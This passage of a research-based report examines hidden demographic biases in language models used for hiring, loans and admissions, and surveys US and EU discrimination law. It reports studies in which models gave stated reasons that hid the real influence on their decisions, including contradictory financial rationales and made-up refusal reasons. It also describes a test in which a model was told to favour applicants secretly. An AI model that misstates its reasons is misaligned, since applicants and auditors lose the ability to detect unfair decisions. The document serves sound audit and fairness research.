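*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that searches for unstated influences on a model's decisions without a predefined list of factors to test. The paper calls a factor an "unverbalized bias" if adding it to an application shifts the decisions significantly in one direction and the model cites it as a reason in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed. This definition counts any systematic effect as a bias, whether or not it is unfair.

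Another language model starts the search by reading 30 sample applications, without the tested model's decisions, and proposing factors that might affect those decisions. It also describes how to add each factor to an application and how to remove it. The system drops factors that the tested model often cites in its ordinary answers, then gives the tested model pairs of applications that differ in one of the remaining factors.

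The system starts with about 200 applications per factor and doubles the sample at each stage. Along the way, it drops factors that are unlikely to reach significance and those that the model cites too often when its decision changes. It applies McNemar's test, which the 14-model name audit also used, to the remaining factors and corrects for the number of factors.

The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, on job applications, loans and university admissions. In one loan application, adding a sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. The finances were identical, but the model's explanation for the rejection was that the applicant's debt was too high relative to income, while its explanation for the approval was that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the debt. Across 2,500 applications, the model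 approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than members of the majority religion. It cited religion in 12.4% of the decisions that changed.

The table gives some of the factors that met both conditions.

| Factor the model favoured | Task | Models affected | Effect, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being a woman | Hiring | 5 of 7 | 2.8–5.1 |
| Black-coded name or affiliation | Hiring | 5 of 7 | 2.7–5.1 |
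| Ability to speak Spanish | Hiring | 1 of 7 | 4.0 |
| Good English | Loans | 3 of 7 | 2.1–4.8 |
| Formal writing | Loans | 2 of 7 | 3.3–4.4 |

In all three tasks, every effect of sex favoured women and every effect of race or ethnicity favoured minorities. The hiring results are not fully independent of the earlier study, because the researchers reused its résumés.

Audits that vary only names would have missed the last three factors in the table, although these can act as proxies for protected characteristics. People who write imperfect English are more likely to be immigrants, and what a model counts as formal writing may depend on dialect. The effects of these factors can also work against the effects of those in the first two rows. For example, the two Gemma models in the study favoured minority applicants for university places, but favoured loan applicants with better English.

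Grok 4.1 Fast had few unstated biases, mainly because it often mentioned applicants' likely race or sex. For one factor related to race, it did so in 67.5% of its ordinary answers, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. The search drops factors that a model mentions this often, so finding no unstated bias doesn't mean that the model ignores them. Grok sometimes called the characteristic irrelevant, and the system counted that as a mention too.

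To check the method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to favour certain applicants, either openly or secretly. The search detected 85% of the secret biases and correctly dropped all the open ones. But it can find only factors that the other language model suggests, and it can't always change one factor at a time. A third of the detected effects have 95% confidence intervals that include zero, so the individual figures are less certain than the direction they share.

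### How the cue changes the verdict

Most audits signal race through only one cue, such as a name, and treat the result as the effect of race. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, compared four cues. They sent 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice to three models, including GPT-5.2. Each prompt indicated the user's race or sex through a name, an explicit statement or an earlier conversation, or indicated race through African American English. The right answer never depended on race or sex.

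In eight of the nine combinations of task and model, at least one signal of race suggested that the model favoured Black users while another suggested the opposite, and their confidence intervals did not overlap. The same was true of sex. An auditor using a single signal would have disagreed with the majority of signals about the direction of the gap in 32% of cases for race and 23% for sex. The majority isn't necessarily right, but two auditors could easily have published opposite conclusions about the same model.

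One reason is that models can infer race much more easily from some signals than from others. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to guess the race of users whose prompts signaled that they were Black, it guessed correctly in 99% of cases with an explicit statement, 9–36% with a name, 10% with dialect and under 2% with an earlier conversation. Signals also change other parts of the prompt, since dialect alters grammar and vocabulary, and an earlier conversation adds a lot of text on other subjects. One of the smaller models never guessed that a dialect speaker was Black, yet dialect changed its advice more than it changed the other two's. That model must have been responding to the wording itself, although the speakers who get different advice would still mostly be Black.

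Tonneau and colleagues recommend testing several realistic signals and reporting each result separately. The signals that matter most depend on the system. Résumés contain names and colleges, while people who ask a chatbot for advice rarely state their race but may well write in dialect.

The verdict also depends on which answer the auditor measures. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, had five older models estimate salaries from 2,484 résumés with male and female versions. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates, by 1% to 3% on average. Part of the gap came from adjectives such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Even when both versions used the same adjectives, three of four models playing an ordinary recruiter gave higher estimates to résumés with male names, titles and pronouns, but only one of four playing a senior expert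 did. Language models might therefore appear to favour women if an auditor looked only at interviews, but men if the auditor looked only at salaries.

In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) found that six small models gave women lower recommendation scores when job adverts used words such as "competitive", and that cooperative language partly reversed this. The preference for women in Karvonen and Marks's tests is therefore not a general rule.

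### Signals inside models that look fair

A model can pass a paired test and still carry a strong internal signal of race. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave Gemma-3 12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the name. The model approved 27.27% of those with white-coded names and 27.13% of those with Black-coded names. Inside the model, however, the average difference between the two versions grew from almost nothing in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last.

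To test whether this signal could affect decisions, the researchers added it at different strengths to the model's middle layers while the model processed applications. At the highest strength, almost all the approvals of white-named applicants became refusals. When the researchers reversed the signal for Black-named applicants who had been refused, the model rarely approved them. In a second model, Qwen2.5, the imbalance ran in the opposite direction.

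This is weaker evidence of bias than it may sound, because the signal is only about 1% as large as the rest of the internal activity and the researchers multiplied it by up to 40. Differences between names of the same race had much less effect, but they were also smaller to begin with. The experiment shows that someone could push the model into discriminating, though its ordinary decisions treated the groups alike. The result is still concerning because Gemma-3 12B is one of the models that developed a gap when Karvonen and Marks added company details.

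*Tracing the Latent Threads* (Hu, Li and Gao, 2026) found that some neurons, a model's individual computing units, are associated with both direct and indirect signals of race. The study tested three open models on clinical notes that either stated a patient's race or hinted at it, for example by mentioning a Spanish interpreter. Despite the overlap, the neurons associated with direct signals corresponded mostly to names of groups, and those associated with indirect signals mostly to countries and languages.

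The researchers then had the models guess patients' race from the hints alone. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly classified 395 of 537 white patients as Asian. Reversing the effect of the direct neurons eliminated the most common error in all three models, while reversing the effect of the indirect neurons left part of it. Hu and colleagues suggest that other parts of the network can compensate for edits to the indirect neurons. This fits with Karvonen and Marks's success in reducing the effect of colleges using a direction they had learned elsewhere. But the experiment doesn't show that the edit would make medical advice fairer, because guessing a patient's race is a different task from treating the patient.

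Measurements of a model's internals can also miss differences in how accurately it answers different users. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, told a model about the user's age, race, religion or other traits and then asked factual questions. The model's internal numbers distinguished true answers from false ones almost equally well for every user, but the accuracy of its answers differed by up to 3.8 points.

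### What each method can detect

| Method | What the auditor needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome statistics | Decisions and each person's group | How the gap arose |
| Paired tests | Permission to submit test cases | Signals that nobody varies |
| LIME and SHAP | Permission to run the model many times | What an input stands for |
| Stated reasoning | The model's written answers | Influences the model doesn't mention |
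| Internal probes and edits | The numbers inside the model | Whether a signal affects ordinary decisions |

Outcome statistics would immediately reveal the 60-point gap produced by the lender that used only zip codes, but not its cause. Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko (2026), in *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models*, point out that a gap by sex may come from direct use of sex, from something sex influences, such as education, or from a background difference such as age. No amount of outcome data alone can separate these causes, and a lender may need a different fix for each.

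A paired test can show that a particular signal changed the result, but it has to use the employer's or lender's actual prompt, as the experiments with company details showed.

Developers often use LIME and SHAP on older, non-language models. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) says these tools estimate how important each input was to a single prediction. For the zip-code lender, they would correctly attribute the decision to zip code but would not show that zip code was a proxy for group membership. If the lender used the 101 small facts instead, the tools would spread the importance across all of them, and none would look suspicious, just as each passes a proxy test that checks one input at a time.

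Some firms may want a language model to turn another model's decision into a readable explanation, which can introduce new errors. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026), the two smallest language models correctly described whether a feature had helped or hurt the person only 71–76% of the time. Most such errors presented a favourable feature as a reason for refusal. When nothing in the prompt seemed to support the refusal, the explanations sometimes included a made-up reason. This happened in 6 of 38 cases when the prompt included the protected characteristics and in 20 of 38 when it left them out.

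Internal probes can find a signal that no decision has yet revealed, but the result depends on the tool used. Tripathy and Buckmann also tried sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can try to name. They found no feature for race this way, even though amplifying the average difference in activity between the groups could reverse decisions. With most commercial models, only the developer can make such measurements. An employer using one can still compare outcomes and run paired tests on its own prompts, but a rejected applicant usually sees only one decision and, at best, the stated reason for it.

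## The law on unintended discrimination in the United States and Europe

In both the United States and the European Union, people can challenge a model that disadvantages a protected group even if nobody intended it to. In the United States they rely on disparate impact, a doctrine the federal government has been abandoning since April 2025 but that private plaintiffs and states can still use in some fields. The EU keeps a similar rule and has added duties for AI developers, though most of these duties do not apply yet.

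### The three steps of a disparate impact claim

The doctrine dates from 1971, when the Supreme Court decided *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* The company required a high school diploma or a pass in a general intelligence test for certain jobs. Neither had much to do with performance at work, and both shut out more Black applicants than white ones. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company because it read the law as aimed at the consequences of employment practices. In 1991 Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the employment discrimination statute.

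The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) lists the three steps a claim now has. The person suing must first show that a particular practice causes a gap between groups. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the person suing can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with a smaller gap.

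If the same steps applied to the lender with two zip codes, rejected applicants would first trace the 60-point gap in approvals to the lender's use of zip code. The lender would reply that zip code predicts repayment, and the applicants would then need to propose an alternative, such as measuring savings directly. Pope and Sydnor's averaging method would close the gap, but a court would be unlikely to consider it equally effective because it eliminates the lender's profit.

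No one has to prove the lender's intent at any step. That suits cases about statistical models, whose developers may not know which inputs stand in for race. Banks, Charles and colleagues (2026), in *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*, argue that the alternatives to this doctrine seldom work, because proof of intent is hard to find in an opaque model and courts don't treat a correlated input as a racial classification. The Office of Legal Counsel stresses that majority groups can use the doctrine on equal terms, so a man or a white applicant could bring a claim over one of the language models that favoured women or Black-coded names.

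The doctrine is harder to apply to AI when fairness and accuracy conflict. Duke Power's diploma rule was unfair and a poor way to choose workers, so removing it improved both fairness and accuracy. Banks and colleagues expect more conflict between the two as models improve, because a more accurate model may pick up more of the inequality that predicts the outcome. They add that the doctrine gives judges little help when closing one gap opens another, as happened in Amsterdam.

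### The federal retreat

In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible", reconsider pending cases based on it, and explore overriding state protections (Executive Order 14281). The EEOC then stopped investigating disparate-impact claims. One of its commissioners, Kalpana Kotagal, objected that employers were using more AI tools with "inherent biases", according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*.

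In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI, the ban on discrimination in federally funded programmes. The Department of Health and Human Services did the same the following July. These changes matter more than they would in employment law, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals can't bring disparate-impact claims under Title VI, so they can't enforce the rule themselves when an agency stops doing so.

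The June 2026 opinion on employment law would also make each step of a claim harder for the person suing. The Office of Legal Counsel wants courts to accept any practice that rationally serves a valid business purpose, and to presume that aptitude tests and background checks are job-related. The person suing would need clear proof that the practice itself caused the gap, and any alternative would have to serve the employer's goals just as well, including on cost. Almost any model that predicts something useful would meet the business-purpose standard. The alternative that Upstart's monitor favoured lowered expected profit, so it would probably not qualify if the same standard applied to lending.

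In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a rule that deletes the "effects test" from its equal-credit regulation. The rule took effect on 21 July, but Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) notes that courts may not accept the bureau's reading of the law. The Federal Trade Commission, or FTC, has declared that its earlier disparate-impact cases exceeded its powers.

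The legal argument about unintended discrimination in lending is over the wording of the statutes. The employment and housing statutes contain phrases such as "otherwise adversely affect", which the Supreme Court read as referring to consequences. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has no such phrase and only forbids lenders to "discriminate against" applicants "on the basis of" a protected trait. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026) concludes that the act covers only intentional discrimination. In 2018 the office had informally advised that the opposite reading was reasonable, but courts then deferred to agencies' reasonable interpretations, so it did not have to decide which reading was best. Some lower courts have accepted disparate-impact claims under the act, and the Supreme Court has never decided the question.

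Even on the narrow reading, the law forbids a lender to choose a neutral input because it expects the input to correlate with race. Deliberate redlining therefore remains illegal, but using a model that learned from data to exclude the same neighborhoods would be legal unless someone could show intent.

### What private plaintiffs can still do

The department's opinions do not bind the courts. The National Women's Law Center's *OLC EEOC Opinion Explainer* (2026) points out that the opinions cannot change Title VII or the rulings that interpret it. Workers can therefore still sue, as the applicants in the Workday case have done. In housing, the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims, and no agency can undo that ruling by changing its regulations. State officials can use state law, as Massachusetts did against the student lender Earnest.

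However, private plaintiffs lose a lot when agencies withdraw. An agency can investigate on behalf of people who don't know that a model rejected them, while a private plaintiff has to suspect a disparity between groups before suing and then fight to get the data to prove it.

The Supreme Court may narrow the doctrine too. In *Louisiana v. Callais*, decided in April 2026, it limited a voting rights provision that Congress had written to cover discriminatory results. Liability under that provision now requires circumstances that strongly suggest intentional discrimination. The ruling concerns electoral districts and does not change employment or housing law. But Banks and colleagues see no obvious reason why the Court would spare disparate impact in those fields, where Congress's instructions were less clear.

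### Colorado's act and the attempts to override it

In 2024 Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on AI, which would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". The law never took effect. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged it, and on 27 April 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement, as Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. On 14 May the governor signed a replacement that omits the duty to prevent discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026).

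The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers automated decisions about jobs, housing, loans, insurance, education, health care and public benefits from 1 January 2027. A company must tell people that it uses such a system and, within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, explain in plain language what part the system played. People can ask to correct wrong data and to have a person reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must look at the underlying evidence and not simply defer to the system.

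These rights would help someone whose file contains a mistake. They would do much less against a proxy, because a reviewer with one applicant's file can't see a gap between groups, and the act doesn't require companies to measure one. The act also doesn't cover several of the systems described in earlier sections. It exempts advertising and content moderation, medical devices under federal oversight, and most hospital decisions other than those about employment.

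Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, usually after giving a company 60 days to fix the problem. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take two-fifths of one employee's time.

The act does preserve Colorado's existing discrimination law, and it clarifies who is liable for a biased tool. The developer and the company that uses the tool can both be liable, each according to its share of the fault, and contracts that shift this liability to the other party are void. In the Workday case, the parties disputed for more than a year whether a vendor could be liable at all.

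The January starting date is uncertain. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that xAI's lawsuit could delay it, and Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, described enforcement as suspended. The attorney general's draft rules of 6 October kept the January date. An accompanying letter promised that enforcement would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. The US Chamber of Commerce wants a grace period of at least twelve months because such a promise isn't binding (Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*).

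In another federal challenge to such laws, the FTC proposed a policy under which companies risk deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with laws like Colorado's, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that Colorado's 2024 act was still central to the federal campaign two months after its repeal.

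Congress has considered overriding state AI laws. A bipartisan House draft in June 2026 would have done so for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft in September combined an override with a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). How far either draft would shield a biased hiring model from state law depends on whether its final wording overrides ordinary discrimination laws as well as laws written for AI.

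### Does disparate impact make firms treat people by race?

Critics of the doctrine often cite *Ricci v. DeStefano*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2009. The city of New Haven gave firefighters a promotion exam, and white candidates did better than Black ones. The city threw out the results, partly because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. White firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued, and the Court ruled that the city had discriminated against them because of their race.

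The Court also found that the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost the lawsuit it feared. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that this shows the doctrine pushes employers to make decisions based on race even when they would not be liable under it. Nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another, so nearly every employer feels this pressure, and the easiest protection is to balance the numbers across groups.

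The objection applies directly to fixes for biased models. Banks and colleagues imagine an employer whose screening model selects white applicants more often than Black ones. If the employer retrains the model on reweighted data, or accepts a less accurate model with a smaller gap, a court that follows the reasoning in *Ricci* could treat either step as discrimination. Amsterdam reweighted its data, and Upstart's monitor recommended searching for such models.

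Defenders reply that the doctrine doesn't demand equal outcomes. An employer may keep a test that produces a large gap between groups if the test is job-related and no equally effective alternative produces a smaller gap. This is a good answer to the charge that the law imposes quotas, but it doesn't fully answer the point about incentives, because gathering evidence that a test is valid costs money and a cautious firm may prefer to adjust its hiring numbers instead.

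Another reply is that changing a model before anyone applies differs from discarding results that people have already earned, as New Haven did after its candidates had studied for months. When a firm picks between two models in advance, every applicant faces the same rule, whatever their race. Banks and colleagues cite the legal scholar Pauline Kim, who argues that such adjustments classify nobody by race. They also cite Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang, who expect courts to see most such adjustments as affirmative action. The Office of Legal Counsel rejects the distinction between changing a model in advance and discarding results afterward. It considers even a race-neutral step to be intentional discrimination if the purpose is to alter the racial balance.

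The objection is strongest against repairs that use group membership in the calculation, such as weights that differ by race. It is much weaker against replacing zip code with a direct measure of savings, which would improve the lender's predictions and help creditworthy people in both groups. But if motive alone determines whether a repair is lawful, even this one would be suspect whenever the lender made it to narrow a gap between groups.

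### When is zip code a proxy for race?

Lawyers and philosophers also disagree about what proxy discrimination is. Tschantz surveyed the rival definitions and found that some depend on statistical relationships, some on causes and others on intentions. Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, sorts them similarly and tests them on the example of a bank. The bank's algorithm has no data on race but uses zip code, and as a result it disproportionately turns away Black and Latino borrowers.

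For Prince and Schwarcz, an input P is a proxy for a trait S if P predicts the outcome T only because it correlates with S. Once S is known, P should add nothing:

P(T | P, S) = P(T | S).

For the lender with two zip codes, zip code meets this condition exactly and is therefore a proxy, because it predicts nothing within either group. Zip code does not meet the condition for Hellman's bank, because in real cities it also reflects wealth and income, which predict repayment among people of the same race.

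The word "only" makes the definition strict. Suppose, in the same example, that each group's repayment rate is 3 points higher in zip 1 than in zip 2. The repayment gap between the zips grows from 6 points to 9, and two-thirds of it still comes from group membership. But zip code now has some predictive power of its own, so under the strict definition it is no longer a proxy.

Under historical accounts, whether an input is a proxy depends on why it is connected to the trait. Zip code tracks race in American cities because of past discrimination in housing, so it counts as a proxy even if it also reflects income. But these accounts fail to count membership in the Facebook group for people at genetic risk of cancer as a proxy, since people with a family illness would seek each other out even in a society with no history of injustice.

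American constitutional law follows the intentional account, under which zip code is a proxy for race only if the bank chose it to exclude people by race. In 1979 the Supreme Court upheld a Massachusetts rule that favoured veterans for state jobs, although nearly 98% of veterans nationally were men, because the legislature had not adopted it to exclude women. By this standard, machine learning would hardly ever produce a proxy.

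| Account | Zip code is a proxy if | Two-zip lender | Hellman's bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical (Prince and Schwarcz) | it predicts repayment only through race | Yes | No |
| Historical | past discrimination explains its link to race | Depends on the town's history | Yes |
| Intentional | the bank chose it to exclude a group | No | No |

Hellman concludes that each account describes a way people use the word, and that the word's meaning alone can't settle which is right. The useful question is whether the law should treat a decision based on zip code as if it were based on race. The answer depends on what discrimination is and why the law gives race special protection. People who think the law should stop past injustice from compounding will lean towards the historical account, while those who think it should punish bad motives will prefer the intentional one.

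Whether a proxy must be intentional also affects attempts to help disadvantaged groups. In July 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi told institutions with federal funding that neutral criteria, including geographic targeting, are unlawful proxies if the institutions use them to advantage a protected group. If intent is required, a university that recruits from Black neighbourhoods to increase diversity may be using a proxy, even though a bank that excludes those neighbourhoods by accident is not.

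A regulator could compare models by how much their decisions reveal about group membership, without having to decide which inputs are proxies. Someone who knew only the two-zip lender's decisions, and guessed A for everyone approved and B for everyone refused, would be right 80% of the time. With the model built on 101 small facts, the same method would be right about 98% of the time. This measure catches complex proxies, but it doesn't separate good reasons from bad ones. If one group had less money, the guesses would also be right more than half the time for a model based only on savings, so someone would still have to ask whether the lender could justify the gap.

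### Direct and indirect discrimination in the EU

EU law distinguishes direct discrimination, which means treating someone less favourably because of a protected trait, from indirect discrimination, which occurs when a neutral-looking rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage. A rule is not indirectly discriminatory if it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Neither form of discrimination requires proof of intent. The necessity requirement serves much of the purpose of the second and third American steps, because a rule is hard to call necessary if a less harmful one would achieve the same aim. Protection against racial discrimination covers work, education, social security, and goods and services, including housing. For religion, age, disability and sexual orientation, the EU's directives cover only work, although many member states go further.

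The EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case involving a geographical proxy for ethnicity in 2015. A Bulgarian electricity company had mounted meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district, where residents couldn't read them, but below two metres elsewhere. The court held that a shopkeeper in the district who was not Roma could rely on the ban on ethnic discrimination, because the practice harmed her along with her neighbours. The practice was direct discrimination if the company had adopted it for reasons related to ethnic origin, and otherwise indirect discrimination unless the company could justify it. A bank that learned from repayment data to avoid the same district would probably be judged under the test for indirect discrimination.

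The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties that apply before anyone complains. Many systems used for hiring, targeted job adverts, credit scoring and public benefits count as high-risk under the act. Their developers must examine the training data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps against them, keep records, and design the system so that people can oversee it. Public bodies and lenders that use such systems must also assess the effects on people's fundamental rights. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The act doesn't define how large a gap in outcomes between groups is unlawful, which is still decided under discrimination law.

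### The dilemma over sensitive data

Checking a model for racial disparities requires knowing, or at least guessing, people's race, but a record of everyone's race, religion or sexual orientation is dangerous in itself. The Dutch tax authority used applicants' nationality to raise foreigners' risk scores, while Amsterdam used similar information to detect bias in its model.

European data protection law restricts the use of data on ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not on sex or age. The AI Act makes an exception for developers of high-risk systems who need such data to find and correct bias. They may use it only where strictly necessary and where other data, such as synthetic records, would not work. They must restrict access to it and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Even with this exception, a lender that has never asked its customers' religion would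 have to start asking, and many might not answer, just as most pymetrics applicants didn't state their race.

The United States restricts the collection of data on protected characteristics in some fields, such as data on race in most lending, and the federal government has been reducing collection in others. Banks and colleagues note that the administration repealed guidance that had encouraged schools to collect racial data on student discipline.

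Separating the people who test a model from those who use it would reduce the danger. An auditor could hold the sensitive data and report only the size of each gap, so that nobody who decides on a loan sees an applicant's race. This protects applicants better than it protects the firm. An American employer that measures a gap and does nothing has created evidence for a disparate-impact claim, and one that acts on it may face a claim like the New Haven firefighters'. Employers have a reason not to measure gaps at all, because doing so raises the risk of both kinds of claim.
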